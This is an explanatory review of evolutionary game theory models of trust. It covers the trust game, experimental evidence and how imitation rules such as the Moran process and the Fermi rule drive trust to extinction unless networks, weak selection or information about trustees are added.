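# Imitation and individual learning as explanations of cooperation and trust in evolving populations

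## What needs explaining, and what are the two kinds of explanation?

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours become common or rare in a population whose members keep meeting, earn a payoff from each meeting, and sometimes change their behaviour. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it to explain conflict between animals. Economists, biologists and physicists now also apply it to human behaviour that seems to leave the person who does it worse off, such as cooperating with strangers or trusting them. Every such model includes an assumption about how individuals change their behaviour. In most models they copy others who earn more, while in a second family of models they learn from their own payoffs.

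Trust is useful for comparing the two assumptions because a clear prediction about it follows from self-interest, and people do not behave as predicted.

### The trust game

Economists usually measure trust with a game for two strangers. The first player, the trustor, has 1 unit of money and can either keep it all (no trust, N) or invest an amount x (trust, T). The experimenter multiplies the investment by g, so the second player, the trustee, receives gx. The trustee then either sends back an agreed share ω of that sum (reciprocation, R) or keeps everything (betrayal, B).

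In the laboratory, players can usually send and return any amount. *The evolution of trust and trustworthiness* (Kumar, Capraro and Perc, 2020) reduces this to a yes-or-no choice for each player, with g fixed at 3. The numbers in the last column are for the case the paper singles out, where the trustor invests everything and a reciprocating trustee splits the proceeds equally.

| Choices | Trustor earns | Trustee earns | With x = 1, g = 3, ω = 0.5 |
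| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T, then R | 1 − x + gωx | (1 − ω)gx | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| T, then B | 1 − x | gx | 0 and 3 |
| N | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 |

We can work out what selfish players would do by starting from the last move and reasoning backwards, a method called backward induction. A trustee holding 3 units can keep all 3 or only 1.5. If the two players never meet again and nobody learns who did what, a selfish trustee has no reason to keep less than 3. A trustor who expects this gets 0 by handing over the money and 1 by keeping it, so they keep it. Both players get the payoffs in the bottom row, although both would be better off with those in the top row. Game theorists call this outcome the subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's plan is still the best one at every point the game could reach.

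The half of that argument about trustees is stronger than the half about trustors. Reciprocating always lowers the trustee's payoff by gωx, whatever the rest of the population does. The effect of trusting on the trustor's payoff depends on the trustees. If a share q of them reciprocate, investing earns 1 − x + qgωx on average, which is more than the 1 earned by not investing whenever q is greater than 1/(gω), or two thirds in the example. So trusting is sensible when enough trustees reciprocate, and trustworthiness is harder to explain than trust.

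This is one way in which the trust game differs from the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of cooperation between two people. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0, while a defector who meets a cooperator earns 1.2 and the cooperator loses 0.2. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so both face the same temptation. In the trust game, the players have different roles and move in sequence, and only the trustee is tempted to exploit the other. If the trustor keeps the money, the trustee's honesty doesn't affect anyone's earnings. Kumar and colleagues consider the resemblance between the two games superficial for reasons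 like these, and they find that behaviour evolves differently in the two.

The public goods game extends the cooperation problem to groups. Each of N players (N here is a number, not the choice of no trust) can pay into a common pot. The pot is multiplied by r and split equally among all players, including those who paid nothing. A contributor therefore gets back r/N of each unit contributed. When r is between 1 and N, each contribution makes the group richer but the contributor poorer. Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024), in *The determinants of trust*, ran this game with four players who each started with 10 units, and set r = 1.6. If all four contribute everything, each finishes with 16. Someone who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything finishes with 22.

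Evolutionary theorists have studied these cooperation games much more than trust. *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) describes trust as underrepresented in the field. Much of what we know about update rules therefore comes from work on cooperation and has to be applied to trust with some care.

### What people do

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, designed the experiment that most later studies copy. They wanted to rule out reputation, contracts and the threat of punishment, the obvious selfish reasons for trusting. Players met once, and a double-blind procedure kept every decision anonymous. Both players started with $10, and the experimenters tripled whatever the trustor sent.

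EconPort, an online handbook of experimental economics, lists the decisions on a page with the same title. Of 32 trustors, 30 sent something. The average amount sent was $5.16, and five people sent the full $10. The trustees' behavior varied much more. Of the 28 who were sent more than $1, twelve returned a dollar or nothing, and another twelve returned more than the trustor had sent. Trustors who sent $5 got back $7.17 on average, and those who sent $10 got back $10.20. Across all pairs, trustors lost an average of about 50 cents.

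A second group of 28 pairs first read a report of what the first 32 had done. Although the report showed many betrayals, trustors still sent $5.36 on average. They also got more back than trustors in the first group, and came out $1.10 ahead. The difference in repayment is weak evidence, since it is only significant at the 10% level, but the stability of trust despite that report is a reason for caution about models that assume people respond sharply to how others have fared.

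The basic result has held up well. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Other researchers usually quote its averages as about half of the endowment sent and about 37% of the available money returned. In an earlier version, *Cultures of Kindness*, which covers 84 replications in 29 countries, mean sending ranged from 9% of the endowment in one replication to 89% in another, and mean returns ranged from 17% to 56%.

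With a multiplier of 3, a trustor breaks even when the trustee returns one third. A return of 37% therefore earns the trustor about $1.10 for each dollar sent, a small reward for the risk. Other evidence is less favourable. Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, cite the economist Colin Camerer's judgement that the return to trust is around zero, and they argue that people who saw the game purely as an investment would keep making bad investments. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* reports two experiments on mobile devices in which investors sent only 29% and 38% of their endowment, and got back on average 60% and 47% of what they had sent.

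These averages do not translate directly into the p and q of a yes-or-no model, where p is the share of trustors who trust and q is the share of trustees who reciprocate. Johnson and Mislin left out experiments with yes-or-no choices because such choices don't show how much a person trusts. An average of half the endowment could mean that half the trustors send everything or that all of them send half. The original experiment was closer to the second case, since 94% of trustors sent something.

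Most of the participants were also Western. Lin and Gelfand, in *Do Conceptualizations and Measures of Trust Reflect a WEIRD Bias?*, count more than 68% of the studies in the 2011 meta-analysis as North American or European, though those regions hold only 17% of the world's people. The earlier studies also relied heavily on students. More recently, Kovacs and colleagues tested 7,236 people in samples representative of the adult populations of Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the UK and the USA. Trustors sent 60%, and trustees returned 34% of the money available to them, including their own endowment. The return was therefore higher as a share of the tripled transfer alone, which is what ω measures.

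A large part of the money that moves in both directions in the trust game looks like plain generosity. In an experiment by the economist James Cox, which Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe, trustors sent $5.97 on average in the ordinary game. Other participants, who knew that the recipient could send nothing back, still sent $3.63. Trustees returned $4.94 in the ordinary game and gave $2.06 when there was no act of trust to repay. Kovacs and colleagues reach a similar view from their survey data. The amount a trustor gave in a game with no possible return predicted how much they sent in the trust game better than anything else measured, though it accounted for only 13% of the variation.

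Confusion and a taste for gambling do not seem to explain the rest. Kumar and colleagues point to experiments in which people who fully understood how to maximise their earnings still trusted others and repaid trust. Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser found that people demand better odds to rely on a person than to accept a lottery with the same payoffs. People apparently mind being betrayed more than being unlucky, which makes the amount of trust in these experiments a little more surprising.

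### Models of evolving populations

An experiment with a single anonymous encounter records how people behave at one moment, given the habits they already have. Evolutionary models are meant to explain where such habits could have come from. They need a list of possible strategies, a game that determines the payoffs from those strategies, and an update rule by which individuals keep or change their strategy. Many also include mutation, a small chance that someone adopts a strategy at random.

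Kumar and colleagues provide a simple example. Each of 500 simulated individuals has a strategy that specifies whether to trust in one role and whether to reciprocate or betray trust in the other, which gives four types. At each step, the computer picks two individuals at random, and each plays the trust game with four randomly chosen others in randomly assigned roles. The second individual then compares the two total payoffs and may copy the first one's strategy, with a probability that rises with the first one's advantage. A round consists of 500 steps, so each individual gets one chance to change per round on average, and the simulation runs for up to 10,000 rounds. The population is well-mixed, meaning that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else.

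Two features of this set-up come from the copying rule, not the trust game. Copying transfers the whole strategy, so those who copy an individual that did well by betraying as a trustee also copy how it behaves as a trustor, even if that behaviour earned nothing. A strategy that dies out cannot return without mutation, because there is nobody left to copy it from.

### Copying others and learning from one's own payoffs

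The two families differ in what an individual has to know. Imitation dynamics require an individual to know what somebody else does and how much it earns them. The best-known versions are the Moran process, in which a more successful individual's strategy is more likely to replace someone else's, and the Fermi rule, which is the pairwise comparison in the example above. The same mathematics can describe genes, with "copying" standing for offspring inheriting a parent's behaviour. Applying it to people requires a stronger assumption, and Zheng and colleagues object that we often see what others do without seeing what they earn.

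Individual learning requires only the learner's own payoffs, which may include payoffs the learner could have received but did not. In introspection dynamics, a player compares its payoff with what another action would have earned in the same situation. The player does not need to know anyone else's payoff, but must understand the game and know how the partner acted or would have acted. Aspiration dynamics require less information, because the player only compares its payoff with a target and tends to switch actions when the payoff falls short. In reinforcement learning, the player keeps a record of how well each action has performed, and one form, Q-learning, also takes expected future rewards into account.

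In the worked example, a trustor who invests and meets a betrayer ends up with 0. An introspective trustor notices that keeping the money would have earned 1 and becomes more likely to keep it next time. An imitator's reaction depends on who is nearby. It may become cautious if its neighbour is a cautious trustor with 1 unit, but it has no reason to stop trusting if its neighbour also invested, met an honest trustee and has 1.5.

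An honest trustee gets 1.5 but could have had 3 by betraying. An imitator who sees a successful betrayer will tend to copy the betrayal, and an introspective trustee will tend to switch to it without seeing an example. By this simple reasoning, moving from imitation to individual learning does nothing for trustworthiness, which was the harder half of the puzzle. But a trustee who learns individually by comparing its payoff with an aspiration of 1 is satisfied with 1.5 and has no reason to change. The effect of individual learning therefore depends on what the learner compares the payoff with, how often people make mistakes, and how much they remember.

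Zheng and colleagues suspect that evolutionary models and behavioural experiments so often disagree partly because modellers habitually assume imitation. Their suspicion combines a mathematical claim, that the update rule decides whether trust and trustworthiness spread through a population, with an empirical claim, that people learn from their own payoffs more than they copy the successful. Either could be true without the other. A learning rule might produce plenty of trust in a simulation without describing how anyone actually learns, and people might be habitual imitators who trust strangers for reasons that the simulations leave out. There is some evidence that experience matters to trustors. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game*, a meta-analysis of 68 studies in which participants met the same partners several times, found that how often a partner reciprocated had by far the largest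 influence on how trust changed. It does not show what people would have done if they had also seen how much everyone else was earning.

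## What happens to trust when people copy those who earn more?

In a well-mixed population whose members copy those who earn more, trust dies out. Some trustworthiness usually remains, but only because trustees lose nothing by being honest once nobody invests. Both results follow from two comparisons of payoffs and hold for the Moran process and the Fermi rule, although these come from different sciences and require people to know different things.

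### The Moran process

Patrick Moran, an Australian statistician, devised the process to study how selection and chance together change the genes in a population of constant size. In the original version, each type had a fixed fitness. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, credit work from 2004 with making fitness depend on a game, and they divide each step of the process into three parts:

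1. One individual reproduces. The chance that it is a particular individual is proportional to that individual's fitness.
2. The offspring has exactly the same strategy as its parent.
3. The offspring takes the place of a randomly chosen member of the population.

The usual formula for the fitness f of an individual with payoff π is

f = 1 − β + βπ

where β, the selection intensity, lies between 0 and 1. At β = 0 everyone has the same fitness and only chance matters, while at β = 1 fitness equals payoff. Fitness cannot be negative, so this formula fails for large losses. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, give the alternative f = exp(βπ), which allows any positive β.

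Suppose that j members of a population of size M use strategy A and the rest use B. The number of A players rises by one if an A player reproduces and the offspring replaces a B player, which happens with probability

[j f_A / (j f_A + (M − j) f_B)] × (M − j)/M

The probability of losing an A player has the same form, with A and B swapped. Dividing it by the probability of gaining an A player gives f_B/f_A, so the strategy with the higher fitness is more likely to gain a player than to lose one.

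Applied to people, the Moran process means that at each step someone gives up their own strategy and adopts another person's, more often a high earner's. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, therefore treat it as a kind of imitation, though it involves no conscious decision. It is hard to believe that people favour others in exact proportion to their success, because they would have to know how everyone in the population is doing. Traulsen and colleagues consider that requirement too strong for many situations.

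### The Fermi rule

The Fermi rule needs only one comparison. A randomly chosen learner looks at the payoff of one other randomly chosen person, and copies that person's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp[(own payoff − other's payoff)/K])

K measures noise and is the inverse of the selection intensity β. The probability of copying is one half if the two payoffs are equal, and it approaches 1 when the other person earns much more and 0 when they earn much less. A given payoff difference has less effect when K is larger. If the other person earns 0.1 more, the learner copies with probability 0.73 when K = 0.1, but only 0.52 when K = 1. Even at low noise, people sometimes copy someone who is doing worse.

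In statistical physics this curve is called the Fermi function, and K would be a temperature. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006) cites the economist Lawrence Blume (1993) and *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* (Szabó and Tőke, 1998) among its earlier users. Blume's players used a curve of this type to choose among all their possible actions, whereas Szabó and Tőke's players could only copy a neighbour's. Szabó and Tőke say they included noise "to permit irrational choices". They also say they chose the rule partly because it suited their method of approximation, and it was not based on observations of how people copy.

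The formula printed in Kumar and colleagues' paper has K outside the exponential, which matters for anyone reproducing their simulations. Used as printed, with their value of K = 0.1, it would make people with equal payoffs copy each other with probability 1/11 instead of 1/2. This is presumably a misprint, since they otherwise describe the standard method.

The strength of selection, β, can matter a great deal in a small population. Traulsen and colleagues consider a prisoner's dilemma among 20 players in which everyone plays everyone else and every defector ends up 21 points ahead of every cooperator. If half the players start as cooperators, the chance that cooperation eventually takes over is 50% at β = 0. By their formula, it falls to about 11% at β = 0.01 and below one in a billion at β = 0.1. A claim that copying "eliminates" a behaviour therefore always assumes some minimum strength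 of selection.

### From single copies to large populations

In a large population the accidents of individual copying average out, and an equation can describe how the share of each strategy changes. The standard one is the replicator equation, according to which a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. With only two strategies, if y is the share of A, this becomes

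dy/dt = y(1 − y)(π_A − π_B)

The Fermi rule leads to a close relative. An A player and a B player meet with a frequency proportional to y(1 − y). The B player then switches with probability 1/(1 + exp[−β(π_A − π_B)]), and the A player would switch with one minus that probability. Subtracting the second from the first gives the net flow:

dy/dt = y(1 − y) tanh[β(π_A − π_B)/2]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 that is almost straight near zero. For small β the equation therefore becomes the replicator equation, apart from a constant that only changes the speed. The Moran process gives the replicator equation with the right-hand side divided by (1 − β)/β plus the average payoff. Under all three equations, the same one of two strategies becomes more common, and only the speed differs.

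Differences in speed can have larger consequences in games with two roles. Traulsen and colleagues show this with Richard Dawkins's "battle of the sexes", a model of courtship in which the best behaviour for each sex keeps changing as the other adapts. The population cycles for ever under the replicator equation, but a large enough population settles on a stable mixture under the Moran version.

Although the trust game also has two roles, selection never causes trustworthiness to recover, so the cycle needed for a similar split between the rules cannot occur.

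### The two forces on trust

As before, p is the share of trustors who trust and q the share of trustees who reciprocate. On average, trusting earns more than keeping the money by

x(gωq − 1)

This advantage is positive only when q is above 1/(gω), the threshold from the previous section. In the standard case of g = 3 and ω = 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. The amount invested changes the size of the advantage but not its sign.

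A trustee who reciprocates gives up gωx whenever a trustor invests, so the average advantage of reciprocating is

−gωxp

This is negative whenever anybody trusts at all, so imitators always move towards betrayal while trust exists.

The product gω appears in both expressions. A higher agreed return makes trust worthwhile at a lower level of trustworthiness, but it also increases what a trustee gains by breaking the agreement. Changing the terms of the agreement therefore can't sustain trust in this setting.

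If more than two thirds of trustees are honest at the start, trustors who invest earn more than those who keep their money, so investing spreads for a while. But the more trustors invest, the more a betrayer earns, and the faster honesty declines. Once fewer than two thirds of trustees are honest, trustors start to copy those who keep their money. Betrayers then have fewer people to exploit, so the pressure on trustees to become dishonest weakens, and it reaches zero when the last trustor stops investing.

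Lim and Masuda (2023) analyse these dynamics for separate populations of trustors and trustees in *To Trust or Not to Trust*. Every state without trust is an equilibrium, whatever the share of honest trustees. If that share is above the threshold, the equilibrium is unstable because a few new trustors would profit and increase in number. Below the threshold, it is stable because they would lose money and disappear. Every path that starts with a mixture of strategies in both populations ends at one of the stable equilibria, where there is no trust.

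### One round of copying

The simulation by Kumar and colleagues has four types, TR, TB, NR and NB. The first letter gives a type's behaviour as a trustor and the second its behaviour as a trustee. Suppose the types are equally common, everyone spends half their time in each role, and the payoffs are those of the standard case.

Investing then earns 0.75 on average (1.5 half the time, nothing the other half), and keeping the money earns 1. As trustees, reciprocators earn 0.75 on average and betrayers earn 1.5. The table shows average earnings over both roles and the expected shares after everyone has had one chance to copy a random person under the Fermi rule with K = 0.1.

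| Type | Average payoff per game | Share before | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TR | 0.75 | 25% | 9% |
| TB | 1.125 | 25% | 33% |
| NR | 0.875 | 25% | 17% |
| NB | 1.25 | 25% | 41% |

A TR player who compares payoffs with an NB player earns 0.5 less and copies the NB player with probability 0.993. The NB player copies the TR player with probability 0.007, so the first event is about 148 times as likely as the second. The difference is much smaller under the Moran process. Even at β = 1, others are only about 1.7 times (1.25/0.75) as likely to copy a given NB player as a given TR player.

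The share of TB players rises even though trusting loses money, because what they take as trustees makes up for their losses as trustors. People who copy them for their success copy both habits, which delays the fall of trust but doesn't prevent it. After one round, the share of trustors who trust has dropped from 50% to 42%, and the share of honest trustees from 50% to 27%. With so few honest trustees, the expected loss from trusting rises from 0.25 to 0.60 per game, and trust falls faster in the next round.

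The calculation uses average payoffs, so it exaggerates how reliably people recognise a better strategy. In the simulation, each person's payoff comes from only four games, with random partners and random roles, so an NB player may be unlucky in all four. If we work through all possible totals for the same starting population, the probability that a TR player copies an NB player is about 0.77.

Kumar and colleagues ran this model 5,000 times from random starting conditions. In the standard case, both trusting types vanished after about 40 rounds. Averaged over the runs, the final population was about 85% NB and 15% NR. They also tried a grid of 400 combinations of the investment x and the returned share ω, and trust ended at zero in all of them. In the laboratory, trustors send about half of their money on average, so this version of the copying model explains trust very poorly.

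### Why some trustworthiness survives

A trustee who never receives an investment earns nothing, whether trustworthy or not. Being trustworthy is therefore no longer a disadvantage once trust disappears. NR and NB then have the same expected payoff, and their shares change only by neutral drift.

Individual payoffs still differ in the simulation, because trustors keep 1 unit and trustees get nothing. A person who happened to be a trustor in three of their four games earns more than one who was a trustor only once. The second person will almost certainly copy the first, including a habit of honesty or betrayal that did not affect either payoff. This kind of luck favours neither habit, so the process amounts to a random walk.

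In a finite population without mutation, a random walk ends when everyone has the same strategy. Traulsen and Hauert show that, under neutral drift, a strategy's probability of taking over equals its current share of the population. *Inter-role reciprocity in evolutionary trust game on square lattices* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this result to trustees, so each trustee strategy's probability of taking over depends on its share when the last investing trustor disappears.

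The 15% figure most likely means that about 15% of the runs ended with only honest trustees and the other 85% with only betrayers, rather than that 15% of people were honest in a typical population. In a population of 500, drift should eliminate one of the two strategies within some hundreds of rounds, and the simulations ran for up to 10,000.

The replicator equations help to explain where the 15% comes from. Taking the two forces above as the growth rates for p and q, and writing c for the threshold 1/(gω), one can show that the quantity

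(1 − p) × q^c × (1 − q)^(1 − c)

stays constant as the population changes. This makes it possible to calculate how much trustworthiness is left when p reaches zero. The result is the same for separate populations and for the four combined types, as long as trusting and honesty are unrelated at the start. For the standard case, it gives the following outcomes.

| Trustors who trust at the start | Trustees who are honest at the start | Highest level of trust reached | Trustees still honest when trust is gone |
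| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 13% |
| 50% | 90% | 59% | 11% |
| 90% | 90% | 92% | 1% |

The first row is close to the simulated 15%. The match may be partly luck, since the replicator equation assumes weaker selection than K = 0.1 implies. However, payoffs from four games are noisy, so the simulation behaves more like weak selection than the value of K suggests.

In the other rows, populations that start out more trusting and more honest end up less honest, because trust lasts longer and betrayers have more time to spread before it collapses.

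The formula also accounts for two patterns that Kumar and colleagues found across their grid. First, the final level of trustworthiness hardly depended on the investment x. The formula does not include x, because a larger investment strengthens both forces equally and only speeds up the process. Second, trustworthiness was about 50% when the returned share ω was very small, and fell steadily as ω rose. Starting from equal shares, the formula gives 25% for ω = 1/3, 13% for ω = 0.5 and less than 2% for ω = 1. Trustworthy players give up little when the agreed return is small, so trustworthiness falls only slightly before trust disappears.

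Kumar and colleagues write in their summary that trustworthiness evolves with some probability. This accurately describes the final counts, but selection in this model never favours trustworthiness; it only stops removing it. The survivors are honest people whom nobody tests, so they are a poor model for trustees in experiments, who receive real money and still return part of it.

### Larger groups and other ways of assigning roles

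The collapse also occurs in larger groups. *The N-Player Trust Game and its Replicator Dynamics* (Abbass, Greenwood and Petraki, 2015) extends the game to groups of any size. Each player is a trustor, a trustworthy trustee or an untrustworthy trustee. Every trustor hands over 1 unit, and the trustees divide these units equally. For each unit received, a trustworthy trustee gives back an amount a and keeps the same amount, while an untrustworthy one gives back nothing and keeps b. Because b is larger than a but smaller than 2a, betrayal benefits the trustee but reduces the group's total payoff.

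If s is the share of trustees who are trustworthy and n the number of trustors per trustee, the payoffs are:

- as − 1 for a trustor
- an for a trustworthy trustee
- bn for an untrustworthy trustee

The group earns most when a single trustworthy trustee serves everyone else. Under the replicator equation, however, trustors die out if even a few untrustworthy trustees are present at the start. Some trustworthy trustees remain, and more remain when a and b are low. Abbass and colleagues explain that low values make trustors disappear sooner, which leaves less time for betrayal to spread. The same effect occurs in the two-player game.

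The only exception is a population that starts with no untrustworthy trustees. With a = 6, it settles at about 45% trustors and 55% trustworthy trustees. Copying cannot introduce a behaviour that nobody has, so this mix lasts until an untrustworthy trustee appears. Wang (2023), in *Evolution of trust in structured populations*, obtained a similar result for a two-player game with the same three strategies. Untrustworthy trustees drive the trustors to extinction, and then the two kinds of trustee coexist.

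The three-strategy game has a serious weakness as a model of trust. Lim and Masuda point out that its trustors can't refuse to trust, so it can't show whether trusting beats not trusting. Players can also change roles by copying. In Abbass and colleagues' example, trustors are citizens and trustees are governors, and citizens who envy the governors become governors themselves. Trust disappears partly because no citizens are left to act as trustors.

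Kumar and colleagues combine the roles of trustor and trustee in one strategy, but Wang and colleagues see no reason why someone who changes their behaviour as a trustee should change it as a trustor at the same time.

Neither assumption explains the collapse. In Lim and Masuda's own 2023 version of the group game, trustors can refuse to invest and players copy only others in their own role, yet trust still dies out. They also tried versions in which each additional investor contributed less than the one before, the same amount, or more. Trust died out in every case, because a trustee who betrays keeps more than an honest one, whatever amount they receive.

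The later model in *To Be a Truster or Not to Be* (Lim and Masuda, 2024) had everyone alternate between the roles and copy others by the Fermi rule, according to average payoff. Trust again failed in well-mixed populations for every way of adding up the investments, and prosocial behaviour was harder to sustain than in the public goods game. Copying also creates difficulties for cooperation, which *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) connects with a general property of rules such as Fermi imitation. The failure of trust is about as robust as a result in this field can be, provided that the population is well-mixed, selection is not too weak and nobody knows a partner's reputation.

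## What must be added before copying produces trust?

Modellers who keep imitation have sustained trust by placing people on networks, changing how they copy, weakening selection, or giving trustors information about trustees. In an anonymous well-mixed population, an honest trustee gives up gωxp on average, so honesty declines whenever anybody trusts. Information can turn that loss into a gain, but networks do so only in some versions of the game. Weak selection leaves the loss in place and makes people respond less to it.

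### Networks

On a network, people play with and copy only those they are linked to. This often helps cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because cooperators form clusters and mostly meet each other.

Trust died out when Kumar and colleagues ran their game on square, triangular and hexagonal lattices, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, and on random networks. In the standard case, slightly more of the survivors were honest on lattices than in the well-mixed population, a difference of around 5%.

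Clustering may help so little here because it gives honest players no advantage over betrayers. If a trustor invests 1 unit, the pair ends up with 3 units whether the trustee splits them or keeps them, so clusters of TR players and clusters of TB players both average 1.5 per game. Clusters of players who keep their money instead of investing average only 0.5, but on lattices the investors' advantage wasn't enough to sustain trust.

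Kumar and colleagues found one exception, on scale-free networks, where a few people have very many contacts and most have few. Trust survived there if people compared total payoffs, but not if they compared payoffs per contact.

Suppose that nobody is honest, that the investment x is 0.1, and that a hub with 50 contacts is the only trustor. The hub is the trustor in half of its games and keeps 0.9 each time, for a total of 22.5. A neighbour with five contacts who keeps their own money and betrays the hub expects about 2.65. If players compare total earnings, the neighbour will almost certainly copy the hub. If they compare earnings per contact, the hub is more likely to copy the neighbour, because the hub earns 0.45 and the neighbour 0.53. With x = 1 the hub would lose all its money and its neighbours would have no reason to copy it, which fits the finding that trust survived mainly at small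 investments.

So the hub spreads trust because it has many contacts, even though trusting loses it money. The simulations support this reading. With x = 0.1 and ω = 0.8, about 45% of the final population were TB players and only 2% were TR players. TR players did best with x = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, at about 15%. But with g = 3 and ω = 0.3, an honest trustee returns only 0.09 of the 0.1 invested. Trusting therefore loses money even if every trustee is honest, so it is hard to call this an explanation of why trust pays.

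Later work on networks gives more mixed results. Lim and Masuda put their 2024 group game, in which everyone plays both roles, on a square lattice and on scale-free networks of 1,024 players. Trusting and honest players survived on both, provided that honest trustees earned enough relative to betrayers. This differs from the earlier lattice result because, in this game, honesty makes clusters of players richer. With one trustor and one trustee, for example, honest trade might earn each of them 0.8, while betrayal costs the trustor 1 and earns the trustee 1, so the pair gains 1.6 from honesty and nothing from betrayal.

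Lim and Masuda also found that when each additional investor contributed more than the one before, trust spread more easily on the lattice but less easily on scale-free networks. Starting with TR players at the hubs helped trust considerably, and so did starting with honest people there who did not invest. Presumably an honest hub makes investing profitable for its many neighbours.

Wang obtained a much less favourable result for networks on which everyone has the same number of neighbours. Under weak selection, investors still died out with each of four copying rules. In Wang's game, each player is either an investor or a trustee, and two players of the same type earn nothing from each other. Clustering is a disadvantage because investors need trustees nearby.

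Wang sees a benefit of networks in that a larger share of trustees can remain honest after the investors have gone. In an example where each player has four neighbours, a state without investors is stable under pairwise comparison as long as fewer than 89% of trustees are honest. In a well-mixed population, the threshold is 56%. But "stable" here means that a few new investors would fail, so the network also makes it harder for trust to return.

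### The exact copying rule

The results so far come mostly from rules under which people sometimes copy a less successful neighbour. Chica, Chiong and colleagues (2018) compared four copying rules in *Effects of update rules on networked N-player trust game dynamics*. They used a networked version of the three-strategy group game, with 1,024 players and 100 runs per setting. Betrayers kept 11%, 33% or 66% more than honest trustees, depending on the setting. The table gives the results for the 66% setting on a square lattice, where each run began with 30% investors, 25% honest trustees and 45% betrayers.

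| Rule | Whom a player copies | Outcome on the lattice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unconditional imitation | The best-paid neighbour, if better paid than the player | No betrayers left |
| Unconditional imitation with a voter rule | As above 90% of the time, otherwise a random neighbour | No betrayers left |
| Proportional imitation | A better-paid neighbour, with a probability proportional to the payoff gap | Betrayers partly dominate |
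| Local Moran process | Any neighbour, more often a better-paid one | Betrayers take over |

Chica and colleagues did not test the Fermi rule. The most similar rule in the table is proportional imitation, but under that rule, unlike the Fermi rule, an agent never copies someone who earns less.

The ranking of the rules also depended on the network. On scale-free networks at 11%, the Moran process and proportional imitation did better than the two unconditional rules, though the Moran process worked only from a narrower range of starting populations. At 66%, none of the four rules produced trust on these networks.

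Unconditional imitation probably succeeds on the lattice because betrayers ruin the investors around them. Those investors switch strategies, leaving the betrayer with no investments to keep. An honest trustee keeps their investors and becomes the best-paid person in the neighbourhood, so everyone there copies them. Under the Moran process, people also copy poorly paid neighbours, so betrayal keeps spreading back into honest areas.

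I would not put much weight on this success as an explanation of human trust, however.

Investors in this model profit when more than a sixth of the nearby trustees are honest, compared with two thirds in the standard two-player case. Under unconditional imitation, the number of investors rose and fell every second step, which suggests that many players kept swapping roles with their neighbours.

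### Chance and weak selection

Weak selection lets behaviours that lose money remain common. Kumar and colleagues raised the noise K in their well-mixed population from 0.1 to 10 and found that about 10% of people still trusted at the end, though only about 1% were both trusting and honest. They also added a single "good samaritan" who always trusts and always reciprocates. A small share of the other 499 players then kept trusting, because there was always a trusting player left to copy.

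Tarnita (2015), in *Fairness and Trust in Structured Populations*, worked out which strategies do better than average when selection is very weak. Each person has a strategy (x, ω), where x is the amount they invest as a trustor and ω the share they return as a trustee, and both can be anything from 0 to 1. In a well-mixed population, selection favours a strategy if

1 + (g − 2)x − gω > 0

With g = 3, someone who invests everything can return up to two thirds and still be more common than average. One way to understand the formula is that mutation and chance keep all strategies about equally common, so the average trustee returns half. An investor then gets back g/2 per unit on average, which is a profit if g is above 2. Returning money still costs the trustee gω. When g is above 2, the most common strategy is therefore to invest everything and return nothing.

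Population structure increases the range of trusting and honest strategies that selection favours, but Tarnita found that the best strategy is still never trustworthy. Every strategy is almost equally common in this limit, so "favours" refers only to small deviations from equal frequency. People choosing at random would also invest half of their money on average, so the resemblance to experiments is not strong evidence.

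Lim (2020), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters*, found much more trustworthiness when chance was assumed to matter more for trustees than for trustors. Lim used the Moran process with separate populations of 50 trustors and 50 trustees, and g = 3. The most common state had no trustworthiness when selection was equally strong in both populations (β = 0.05), but had full trust and almost full trustworthiness when selection on trustees was much weaker.

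Lim's formula for the Moran process shows how much the strength of selection matters. Suppose that all trustors invest everything, all trustees return half, and one trustee starts to return nothing. With a selection strength of β = 0.05, this betrayer's strategy has a 6.8% chance of taking over the trustee population. One honest trustee's strategy has only a 0.25% chance of taking over a population of betrayers. If selection is a tenth as strong, the two probabilities are 2.4% and 1.7%, both close to the 2% expected from chance alone. Trustworthiness then drifts up and down, and trustors invest when trustees return more than a third and stop when they return less.

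The population still spends long periods with little trust, so average levels of trust and trustworthiness are only middling. The assumption that trustees respond less to payoffs than trustors is also hard to defend for the standard game, in which a trustee gains 1.5 by betraying and a trustor gains at most 0.5 by trusting. One would expect trustees to respond more. Lim's alternative assumption of a small trustee population has the same effect as weak selection and is easier to believe, since there are often fewer sellers than buyers.

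### Information about trustees

Suppose that a trustor knows the trustee's habits with probability k, and invests in that case only if the trustee is honest. Trustors who know nothing invest with probability p. An honest trustee now receives more investments than a betrayer, and the average advantage of reciprocating becomes

gx[(1 − ω)k − ω(1 − k)p]

With k = 0, this is the earlier disadvantage, −gωxp. But if k is greater than ω, it is positive even when everybody trusts. In the standard case, honesty is always more profitable if trustors are informed in more than half of their encounters. Trustees then become honest, and trusting becomes profitable even when nothing is known about the trustee.

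If k is lower, say 0.3, honesty is more profitable than betrayal only while fewer than 43% of uninformed trustors invest. Honesty therefore spreads when trust is rare, which makes trust profitable again. Once trust is common, betrayal becomes more profitable and spreads, so trust rises and falls in a cycle instead of collapsing.

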